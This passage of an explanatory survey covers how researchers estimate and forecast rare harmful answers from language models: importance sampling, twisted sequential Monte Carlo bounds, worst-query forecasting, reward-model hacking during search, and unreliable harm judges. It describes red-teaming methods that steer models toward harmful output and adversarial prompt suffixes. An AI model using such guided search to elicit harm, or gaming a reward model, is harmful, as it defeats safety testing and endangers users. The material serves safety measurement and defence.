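The weighted value of any token drawn from this proposal is exactly the risk, so one draw is enough. But building the proposal requires already knowing that the risk is 0.0209.

Whole answers work the same way if the proposal model follows Yang and Klein's rule with exact harm values at every step. By the Bellman equation, the rescaling then amounts to dividing by the harm value of the current prefix:

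$$q(v\mid\text{prefix})=P(v\mid\text{prefix})\,\frac{h(\text{prefix}+v)}{h(\text{prefix})}.$$

The weight of a finished answer is the product of $P/q$ over its tokens. In that product each harm value appears once above the line and once below, and all of them cancel except the first and the last:

$$w(y)=\frac{h(\text{empty prefix})}{h(y)}=\frac{\rho}{1}=\rho.$$

This proposal writes only harmful answers, so the last harm value is 1. One sample from a model steered by perfect harm values would therefore be enough to determine the model's query risk without steering.

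Trained estimators are imperfect, but even a rough proposal can help a good deal. Steering at $\lambda=5$ gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28. The weighted values are then 0.0014, 0.087 and 0.043. They still average 0.0209 under the steered probabilities, but their variance is about a tenth of that from drawing tokens from the original model, so the tester needs only about a tenth as many draws for the same precision.

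### When the proposal model misses something

A risk estimate that is correct on average over many runs can still be wrong in almost every run. Suppose the estimator gives B a harm value of 0.0001 instead of 0.10, and the proposal uses these values. It then almost never picks B, and 100 draws have a 94% chance of missing it entirely. A and C both have a weighted value of 0.0129, so the tester sees 100 identical results and concludes that the risk is 1.3%, with no sign of uncertainty, when it is really 2.1%. In the occasional run that includes B, that one draw has a value of 12.9 and raises the estimate to about 14%.

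The errors are lopsided because an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average can be ten times too high in at most one run out of ten, but ten times too low in nearly all of them. A low estimate of query risk is therefore less trustworthy than a high one.

### An altered copy as the proposal model

Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a proposal model, an altered copy of the model under test that gives harmful answers more readily, instead of using a reward model or a value estimator. Importance sampling allows this because it only requires the probability of each sampled answer under both models. A heavily altered copy produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the original model's, and the importance weights become more uneven. The researchers therefore tuned the degree of alteration on a tenth of the queries and used one proposal model for all of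 them.

With 1,000 weighted samples per query, most of the estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. With 500 weighted samples, the method also detected some risk on many more queries than ordinary sampling did with 1,000. The reduction in computing time is probably smaller than the reduction in samples, since every answer has to go through both models.

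They ran a similar test to see how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would flatter the user or make up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault, which fits the theory because ordinary sampling already works well for common events.

The researchers checked the estimates for harmful queries only where 10,000 ordinary samples had included at least one harmful answer. The estimates agreed with sampling on those queries, which supports the method for probabilities down to about $10^{-4}$. Below that, where testers most need importance sampling, the estimates could be much too low without anyone noticing. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single questions to models that do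 not reason before answering.

### Can anyone measure one in a billion?

The evidence on rarer events comes from a related problem. Wu and Hilton drew inputs at random and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token. This probability poses the same statistical difficulty as a query risk, but it differs from one because the randomness is in the prompt. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. To find the true values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of input. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs.

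Two versions of importance sampling performed best. The next best methods fit a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolate into its tail, so they need no examples of the rare event. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, which at these probabilities is hardly better than always guessing the same number.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) got less encouraging results for importance sampling on the same models. For the rarest tokens, its search often found no input that produced the target, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring had partly hidden this problem. Their score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that can turn zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting that formula requires the true probabilities, which a tester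 would not have in practice.

The best method also depended on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that searches the model's internal numbers instead of its inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it performed best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates. Parulekar and Liu caution that their estimates are diagnostic evidence and do not certify that a model is safe.

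Importance sampling also has a limit that tuning can't remove, because it has to find examples of the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Searching for an input that produces a particular hash is hopeless, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling over prompts would fail in the same way for a model that gave harmful answers only after an equally unguessable trigger.

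### A bound from each side

In the example with the faulty value for B, the tester would have worried less if they had had an upper limit on the risk as well as an estimate. Zhao and colleagues show how to get both upper and lower limits with their method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers the model using value estimates called twist functions.

With the 0-or-1 harm score as the potential, let $\sigma(y)=P(y)\,r(y)/\rho$ be the distribution of harmful answers as the original model would write them. If $W(y)=P(y)\,r(y)/q(y)$ is the weighted score of one sample, then $W=\rho\,\sigma/q$, so

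$$\ln W(y)=\ln\rho+\ln\frac{\sigma(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Averaging this over answers from the proposal model gives one bound, and averaging it over answers from $\sigma$ gives the other:

$$\underbrace{\ln\rho-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)}_{\text{average over }q}\;\le\;\ln\rho\;\le\;\underbrace{\ln\rho+\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)}_{\text{average over }\sigma}.$$

KL divergences are never negative, so the first average is too low and the second too high unless the proposal is ideal. In the faulty example, using harm values in place of the scores, the bounds on the risk are 0.013 and 0.18, and the true value of 0.0209 is near the lower one. A gap this wide would show the tester that the proposal misses something, which 100 identical draws did not reveal.

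The logarithm of $W$ is minus infinity for any harmless sample, so the lower bound from single samples is usually worthless. Zhao and colleagues therefore average the weights of many samples before taking the logarithm, and both bounds approach the true value as the number of samples grows. For the upper bound, one of the samples must be an exact draw from $\sigma$, and the program keeps that sample whenever it drops and copies partial answers.

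That exact draw is hard to get. The obvious way is to run the original model until it gives a harmful answer, which takes a million attempts on average if the risk is one in a million. Two-sided bounds are therefore most useful for checking a proposal on events that are rare but still common enough to sample directly. The inequalities also hold only on average over many runs, so an estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of the true value.

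Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a small model that writes children's stories. The undesirable output was a story that a classifier rated as toxic with more than 99% confidence. The unaided model could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one, so the probability was presumably a few in a million. Plain importance sampling with the unaltered model as the proposal generally produced no such story and gave no useful lower bound. When they added a step that copied some partial stories and dropped others, the two bounds eventually met. Using the learned twist functions to guide each token choice made the bounds meet with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and copying and dropping then made no further difference.

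This is the most direct evidence that value-guided decoding can measure the risk of harmful output without steering, as well as find failures, because the proposal was the model itself, steered by estimates learned from a classifier's scores. However, the story model had no trained refusals to overcome and was far smaller than the chat models Angell and colleagues tested.

### The same question in other words

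A precise estimate of query risk applies to one exact wording. The spread of several orders of magnitude that Angell and colleagues found among rewordings came from 25 versions of each query by Grok-3, a commercial chat model. (Grok-3 refused to reword four of the 313, which left 309.)

Some of that spread could be noise, because the highest of 25 rough estimates will usually be too high. To check, the researchers took 100 of the queries and drew 100 fresh answers each for the original wording and the rewording with the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4. The differences are therefore real, but they do not show that rewording makes a request riskier in general, because the researchers compared one wording with the worst of 25.

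### From one query to a deployment

A million queries with a risk of $10^{-6}$ each lead to one harmful answer on average. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%,$$

with a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. If the queries have different risks, the formula becomes $1-\prod_i\big(1-\rho(x_i)\big)$. As long as each risk is small, this is close to $1-e^{-\sum_i\rho(x_i)}$ and depends almost entirely on the sum.

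The sum doesn't show how concentrated the risk is. If 1,000 of the million queries each have a risk of $10^{-3}$ and the others have none, the expected number of harmful answers is still one, and the chance of at least one is still about 63%. But a person who finds one of the risky queries and sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 0.1% when the risk is spread evenly.

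*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes three quantities. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once. Worst-query risk is the highest query risk (the paper's "elicitation probability") in the deployment, and behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen level. All three depend on queries that nobody has sent yet, so a developer has to forecast these quantities from a much smaller test.

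### Forecasting the worst query

The worst-query risk rises with the number of queries because a larger set is more likely to include a bad one. Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a regular pattern. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have a query risk of at least $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 0.1% a risk of at least $10^{-4}$. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer, the next exponents are about 2.67 and 1.78, which gives a forecast worst-query risk of about 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000.

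Their method does this with a straight line. It converts each query risk into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln\rho),$$

and fits a line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of $1/n$ gives the forecast for $n$ queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that shows that the largest values in a sample follow one of a few standard patterns under fairly general conditions. Ten points are not many, though. If the riskiest 0.1% in the example had started at $10^{-4.5}$, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.003 instead of 0.017.

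To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics of dangerous information. They put these queries to two Claude models and the corresponding base models, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the results of deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

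The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually close but sometimes far off, and a developer with a single test set cannot tell whether their forecast is one of the close ones.

Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of about 0.8 orders of magnitude for behaviour frequency and 1.3 for aggregate risk. The simpler method was off by 4.0 and 2.5 orders of magnitude, respectively.

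In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues saved computing by measuring the probability of one specific harmful text, or of a key word within it, instead of the query's real risk. This can understate the risk, as in the problem of the 1,000 improbable answers, because a model can be very unlikely to write one particular sentence and still quite likely to say the same thing in other words. They also ran a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst-query risk would exceed 0.5. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the risks in this check were probably large, which leaves less room for error on that scale.

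The researchers say their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, while popular chatbots answer billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, but the study does not measure how accurate the forecasts remain after such changes.

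Angell and colleagues forecast from estimates of the query risk itself. If a share $F(\tau)$ of the test queries has a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of the test queries exceed some level, 300 new queries have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The researchers pooled their 7,725 rewordings and used a random 30% to forecast the rest. They report a close match at several levels of risk but give no error figure. The test was easy because the part they forecast was little more than twice the size of the part they used, and rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both.

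Their formula also cannot extrapolate beyond the test set. Above the highest risk found there, $F(\tau)$ equals 1, so the forecast is zero however many new queries arrive. Jones and colleagues' line does extend further, but it is fitted mostly to stand-ins for query risk. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the line-fitting method, which would combine the strengths of both. They also suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts, because a forecast for a real deployment depends on how often people ask each kind of question.

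## When do reward models and judges mislead the test?

Every failure rate and risk estimate so far depends on judging which answers are harmful. In a guided test, the reward model, the value estimator and the judge make or predict these judgments, and errors in each lead to different false conclusions.

Suppose the murderer in the novel from the earlier examples is the widow, and the reward model gives a high score to any answer that names a murderer. Guidance then pushes the chatbot to accuse a gardener who isn't in the book, and away from a hint about who inherits the house, which would reveal that the widow did it. A judge who has read the book rejects the gardener answer, and the tester wrongly concludes that the chatbot is safe. Even if the reward model is perfect, an error in the value estimate can hide the same failure. If the estimator gives a low harm value to answers that begin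 by discussing the house, the search will rarely complete those answers.

The judge can count a harmless answer as a failure, as when it accepts the gardener, or miss a real failure, as when it rejects the hint about the house. Only the judge can count a harmless answer as a failure, because the reward model and the value estimator only determine which answers reach it. But they can send it many answers that look harmful, which gives a weak judge many more chances to be wrong.

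### When a higher score stops meaning more harm

Searching for high scores makes a reward model's errors matter more, because an error can produce a high score just as real harm can. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

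With enough optimisation against a reward model, the true quality of a language model's answers can fall while the reward model's score is still rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The usual starting point is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against reward models of several sizes and scored the results with a separate reference reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as the measure of over-optimisation.

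Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N sampling and some related methods, the true reward can change direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows the true reward to keep rising throughout. Whether there is a turning point depends on how the reward model's scores relate to the true reward. A tester can look for one by raising the guidance strength in steps and having an independent judge count the harmful answers at each step.

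Even rare errors can determine what a search finds. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmless but the judge labels them harmful, and that the reward model scores them above every truly harmful answer. If the tester samples 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one that the judge labels harmful, that answer will actually be harmless at least 63% of the time. With 500 answers, this rises to 99%.

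The calculation comes from *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), which studies the protective version of the problem, where a system uses best-of-N sampling but considers only answers that pass a safety filter. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts and used HarmBench, a widely used classifier of harmful answers, to decide which were really unsafe. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% when the system sampled one answer to 13.4% when it chose among 256.

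With a different reward model, the figure fell to 6.8%, although the answers, the filter and the HarmBench labels were all the same. Wachi and colleagues trace the difference to cases where both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter, so the reward model's ranking decided between them. A likely reason is that Dai and colleagues had trained the first reward model only on helpfulness, and an answer that complies with a harmful request may well score highly on that scale. More search can therefore make a system safer or less safe depending on the reward model, though errors by the HarmBench classifier may explain part of either trend.

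Token-by-token guidance has similar problems. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which ARGS fails when the guidance is strong. In the first, which Khanov and colleagues had already found, the reward falls, so the tester can see that something is wrong. In the second, the reward keeps rising while GPT-4's ratings get worse. The share of answers it rated a win or a tie dropped below 40%. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this second failure in the paper's tests.

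In a search for harm, the over-optimised text may be gibberish full of alarming words, an agreement to help followed by no actual help, or invented detail. Gibberish is easy to notice, even if it is weak evidence about the model's safety, but the other two can be fluent. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that agreed to help make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. The invented mortgage debt that Wang and colleagues presented as a successful attack is harder to classify, because a false claim about a real person can also do harm.

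### How much can a small value error change the output?

Even with a perfect reward model, errors in the value estimates can send the search to the wrong tokens. Einbinder and colleagues put a limit on the damage at a single step. They measure it by total variation, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over next tokens is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|.$$

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any set of tokens. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. If every value estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth and the guidance strength is $\lambda$, the steered distribution differs from the one that perfect values would give by at most

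$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{|\lambda|\,\eta}{2}\right).$$

At $\lambda=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the limit is about 0.24. In the worst case, the estimator overestimates one group of tokens by 0.1 and underestimates all the others by 0.1. That multiplies the group's odds by $e^{2\times5\times0.1}$, or about 2.7. A group that should have a probability of 0.38 then gets 0.62, which is the largest shift for any starting probability. Doubling either the strength or the error raises the limit to 0.46.

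The limit applies to one token, and differences can build up over an answer. If each of ten steps can shift the probabilities by 0.24, the distributions of ten-token texts can differ by as much as 0.94, so at this strength the limit guarantees almost nothing about a whole answer.

Actual errors may do much less damage. An estimator that is too high by 0.1 for every token steers exactly like a perfect one, because only differences between tokens matter. When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates used in Controlled Decoding, the share of harmless answers hardly changed. But they used $\lambda=0.2$, where an error of 0.1 can shift the probabilities by only 0.01, and probing often requires much stronger guidance. Random noise is also a mild test because probing favours whichever tokens the estimator overrates.

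### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the kind of text that attacks produce. Its researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 of those that it had flagged as harmful. They rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper prints 78% beside the harmful answers and 22% beside the harmless ones, but the counts give the reverse.)

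So 78% of the flags in this sample were false alarms, even though the labelling rules favoured the attacks by counting partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to requests sent without rewording, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing JailJudge's threshold did not solve the problem.

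Even a judge that is right about nearly all answers can be wrong about half of those it flags, as in these results, if few answers are harmful. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of which are harmful, and a judge is right about 99% of the harmful ones and 99% of the harmless ones. It flags 99 answers of each kind, so half of its flags are wrong. If only ten answers were harmful, about 91% of the flags would be wrong. The same problem arises in a search for rare failures, where most answers are harmless. Because people labelled only flagged answers, the study cannot show how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed.

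False alarms can also change which attack seems to work best. In one comparison, the method that samples the most answers had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed were harmful. This correction can underestimate the success rate when a request has several flagged answers, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful.

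The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently had a 22% chance of being right, ten flags would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a phrase that misleads the judge in one answer may mislead it in all ten.

### What counts as a successful attack?

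Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

To see how much this matters, the researchers gave the same answers to eight automated evaluators. The answers came from two Llama models under two attacks, one that adds text to the prompt and one that changes the model's internal activity. One researcher labelled all 1,040 answers from the first attack and judged that it had succeeded in 48. An answer to a serious request, such as one about weapons or hacking, counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. An answer to a lesser request, such as one for fake news, counted only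 if it could cause harm, which ruled out obvious jokes.

The table compares the evaluators' verdicts with these labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It is more informative than accuracy here because an evaluator that never reported a success would be right 95% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Kappa | Successes missed | False alarms |
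|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
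| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The evaluators agreed unanimously on 928 answers, nearly all of them failed attacks, and disagreed on 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. This also helps explain why the HarmBench classifier was right on 97% of the answers here but did no better than chance in parts of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Wan and colleagues included hundreds of easy refusals, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* had screened out most such answers.

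The choice of evaluator can change which of the two models looks safer. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer, mainly because it failed to flag 14 answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look less safe, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned dangerous subjects such as bombs. The human labels show no clear difference between the models.

The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an attack as successful. One prompt asked GPT-4o to rate harm from 1 to 5. The attack's success rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published studies. Another prompt produced ratings mostly at the two ends of its scale, so changing the cutoff made little difference.

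A kappa of 0.81 means only that an evaluator agreed closely with one person's labels under one set of rules. The researchers treat those labels as a reference point rather than the truth. They also found that a written rule is not enough to label every case, since an annotator who can tell whether code would work may be unable to check a claim about an unfamiliar country.

### Why refusals and harmful answers do not add up to 100%

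Many of LLaMA-2's guided answers in the study by Wang and colleagues neither refused nor did harm, and an answer can also do both. In general,

$$P(\text{harmful})=1-P(\text{refusal})-P(\text{neither})+P(\text{both}).$$

Of the labelled answers, 6.5% contained no refusal phrase. Counting all of these as harmful, and no others, would give a harmful rate of 6.5%. But 2.6% of all answers had no refusal phrase and were harmless, while 0.7% had one and were harmful. Correcting for both gives a harmful rate of 4.6%. Some of the harmful answers contained a refusal phrase because the list of phrases includes expressions as common as "never" and "is not".

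The share of answers without a refusal phrase can understate harm. Under the attack on the models' internal activity, this share was 76.5% for Llama-2 and 83.1% for Llama-3. Six of the seven other evaluators reported higher rates of harm for both models, although nobody labelled these answers by hand. A test should therefore report refusals, harmful answers, and answers that are neither as separate categories.

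### When the same model guides the search and grades it

If the reward model and the judge share an error, the judge can't correct it. A judge that also treats any named murderer as a spoiler will count every accusation against the gardener as a success. It will also miss the hint about the house, which the search already avoids. The test reports false failures and misses real ones, and the judge's agreement with the reward model makes the results look more reliable than they are.

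The experiments by Einbinder and colleagues have some of this circularity. They used Llama-3.1-8B both to label the training answers for their value estimator and to judge whether the steered answers were harmless. It was also one of the models they steered. If it wrongly labels some type of answer as safe, the estimator learns to favour that type, and the final grading counts those answers as harmless.

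One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a judge's scores while it searches. On this attack's outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, a separate judge, JailJudge, was slightly worse than guessing at telling harmful answers from harmless ones. For the attacks that the researchers followed step by step, people did not rate answers from later in the optimisation as clearly more harmful than earlier ones.

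A second judge helps only if it makes different errors from the first. When all the other judges got an answer wrong, the remaining judge was much less accurate than usual, with accuracy falling from 54% to 17% in one case. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially if they have similar training data.

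People can catch errors that the automated judges share if they check both flagged and unflagged answers. Checking the flagged answers shows how many are false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find when they are rare. If people read 300 of 10,000 unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are harmful, which still allows for around 100 missed failures. Checking also cannot recover harmful answers that the search never generated. Finding those requires a search that does not use the same reward model, such as ordinary sampling or the diverse sampling of Hajra and colleagues.

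### Using guided search to find the reward model's mistakes

Guided search can also look for errors in the reward model itself. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that does this and then retrains the reward model on what it finds.

REFORM searches for answers whose quality is known in advance but which the reward model scores wrongly. It takes a language model that reliably writes good answers and guides it towards low rewards. It also takes a model that writes bad answers and guides it towards high rewards. An extra term keeps the text close to what each model would normally write. The reward model has made a mistake if it scores a generated good answer below a known bad answer to the same prompt, or a generated bad answer above a known good one.

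Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM's search with random changes to the text and with having a large language model rewrite it according to chosen attributes. REFORM found both bad answers with undeservedly high scores and good answers with undeservedly low ones, while the other methods found the first kind but mostly failed to find the second.

Pathmanathan and Huang then added the corrected comparisons to the original training data, making it about 10% larger, and retrained the reward model from scratch. On average, the new version lost less accuracy when the test answers contained padding, repetition, misspellings or unusual capital letters, though it did slightly worse on the capital letters. On ordinary test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another, or by about three and nine pairs out of 512. When they instead continued training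 the old reward model on the corrections alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

The corrections also depend on the first language model writing only good answers and the second only bad ones. If a supposedly good answer is actually harmful, its low score was correct, and retraining teaches the reward model to make a mistake. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assessed whether the answers were good or bad as intended, but people did not label them before the retraining. Pathmanathan and Huang left out human labeling because of its cost and suggest adding it in practice.

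## Can the same methods make models safer?

REFORM uses guided search to repair a reward model. Developers can also repair the language model by generating the bad answers it rarely gives and training it to give them even less often. Or they can leave the model unchanged and use estimates of harm to block risky tokens while it writes.

### Training on rare bad answers

Reinforcement learning directly corrects only the answers the model writes during training, so it has fewer chances to correct bad answers as they become rarer. Suppose the chatbot that must not reveal a novel's ending now does so once in 10,000 answers. If each training step uses 200 of its answers, only about one step in 50 will include a spoiler.

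*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) proposes RePULSe, a training method that gets the bad answers from a second model. If the second model reveals the ending in a fifth of its answers, about 40 of every 200 will contain spoilers.

The method starts from a description of the answers it needs, which should have a low reward but still be fairly likely under the model. If $P(y)$ is the model's probability of an answer and $R(y)$ is its reward, the target distribution is

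$$\sigma(y)\propto P(y)\,e^{-\beta R(y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours low rewards more strongly. This is the formula for steering a whole answer, pointed towards low rewards. Nobody can sample from it exactly, so RePULSe trains a proposal model, which may begin as a copy of the original, to imitate it.

The proposal model's answers will not match the target distribution exactly, so importance sampling corrects for the difference. It weights each answer by $P(y)e^{-\beta R(y)}$ divided by the answer's probability under the proposal model, then rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, raw weights of 6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

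The original model then learns from two sets of answers. Its own answers serve for ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward. The weighted answers from the proposal model show it what to make less likely. Together, the two parts minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[R(y)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}[\ln P(y)],$$

with $\sigma$ held fixed during each update. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the second part counts, and at zero only ordinary reinforcement learning remains. Both models keep training, and the target changes with the original model. Once the chatbot has stopped naming the murderer, for instance, the target puts more weight on whatever other spoilers remain likely.

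A proposal model that finds only one kind of failure would leave the others in place. Suppose half of the spoilers in the target distribution, $\sigma$, name the murderer and half reveal who inherits the house, while the proposal model, $q$, only ever names the murderer. Then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\sigma)$ is 0.69 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, because $q$ gives no probability to the inheritance spoilers. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal model to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,q)$, using a modified version of a technique from their earlier work on twist functions.

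### What RePULSe achieved

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small early language model, completed a single prompt with at most two tokens, and an output was bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE, quickly reduced that probability but then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, at nearly the same average reward.

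Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models, one with 135 million parameters that wrote up to 20 tokens and one with a billion parameters that wrote up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary and adversarial ones. They compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE and a version of REINFORCE that penalised low rewards more heavily. They also included a version of RePULSe in which the model served as its own proposal, which tests whether a separate proposal model is worth having.

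An answer counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a strict cutoff, which the researchers chose so that most answers below it were obviously bad when they read them. Average quality was the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. On the larger model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the baselines between average quality and the frequency of bad answers. On the smaller model, it did so only where bad answers were already least frequent.

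The same reward model supplied the training signal and labeled test answers as bad, so its errors could also affect the results. The test was also too small to measure the failures that concern Zhao and colleagues, which occur once in a million answers. Each trained copy of the larger model gave only 10,000 test answers.

The RePULSe paper also tested robustness with an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a prompt. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 answers to the altered prompt scored below the cutoff. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts, so one prompt's result changes the rate by ten percentage points.

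RePULSe samples answers from two models, which roughly doubles the computation per update. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same number of sampled answers, so RePULSe made half as many updates as the baselines. Making fewer updates mattered little when the model had nearly stopped improving. But in settings with a weaker penalty for changing the model, where longer training still helped a lot, RePULSe fell far short of the baselines.

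Zhao and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. A large model with good safety training may be a harder case, because it gives so few bad answers at the start that the proposal model has little to learn from.

Training barely changes tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. Lyu and colleagues argued this about refusals, and it applies equally when training lowers an answer's probability. RePULSe may therefore mostly make bad openings rarer and do less about what follows them, the same weakness as in shallow safety alignment. The robustness test does not rule this out, because the attack changed the prompt instead of writing part of the answer.

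### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues directly trained a model to refuse even after a harmful opening. They built 256 examples, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model was trained to refuse from the start, and the other half, it was given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained to continue with the refusal. In the novel example, the chatbot would be given "The murderer turns out to be" and learn to continue with "I'd rather not spoil the ending."

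Training only on refusals could make a model refuse too much, so the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's answers from before the repair. They could not repeat Llama-2's safety training from scratch, so they applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already received that training from its developer.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
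| Shortest harmful beginning | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Longest harmful beginning | 57.0% | 4.5% |
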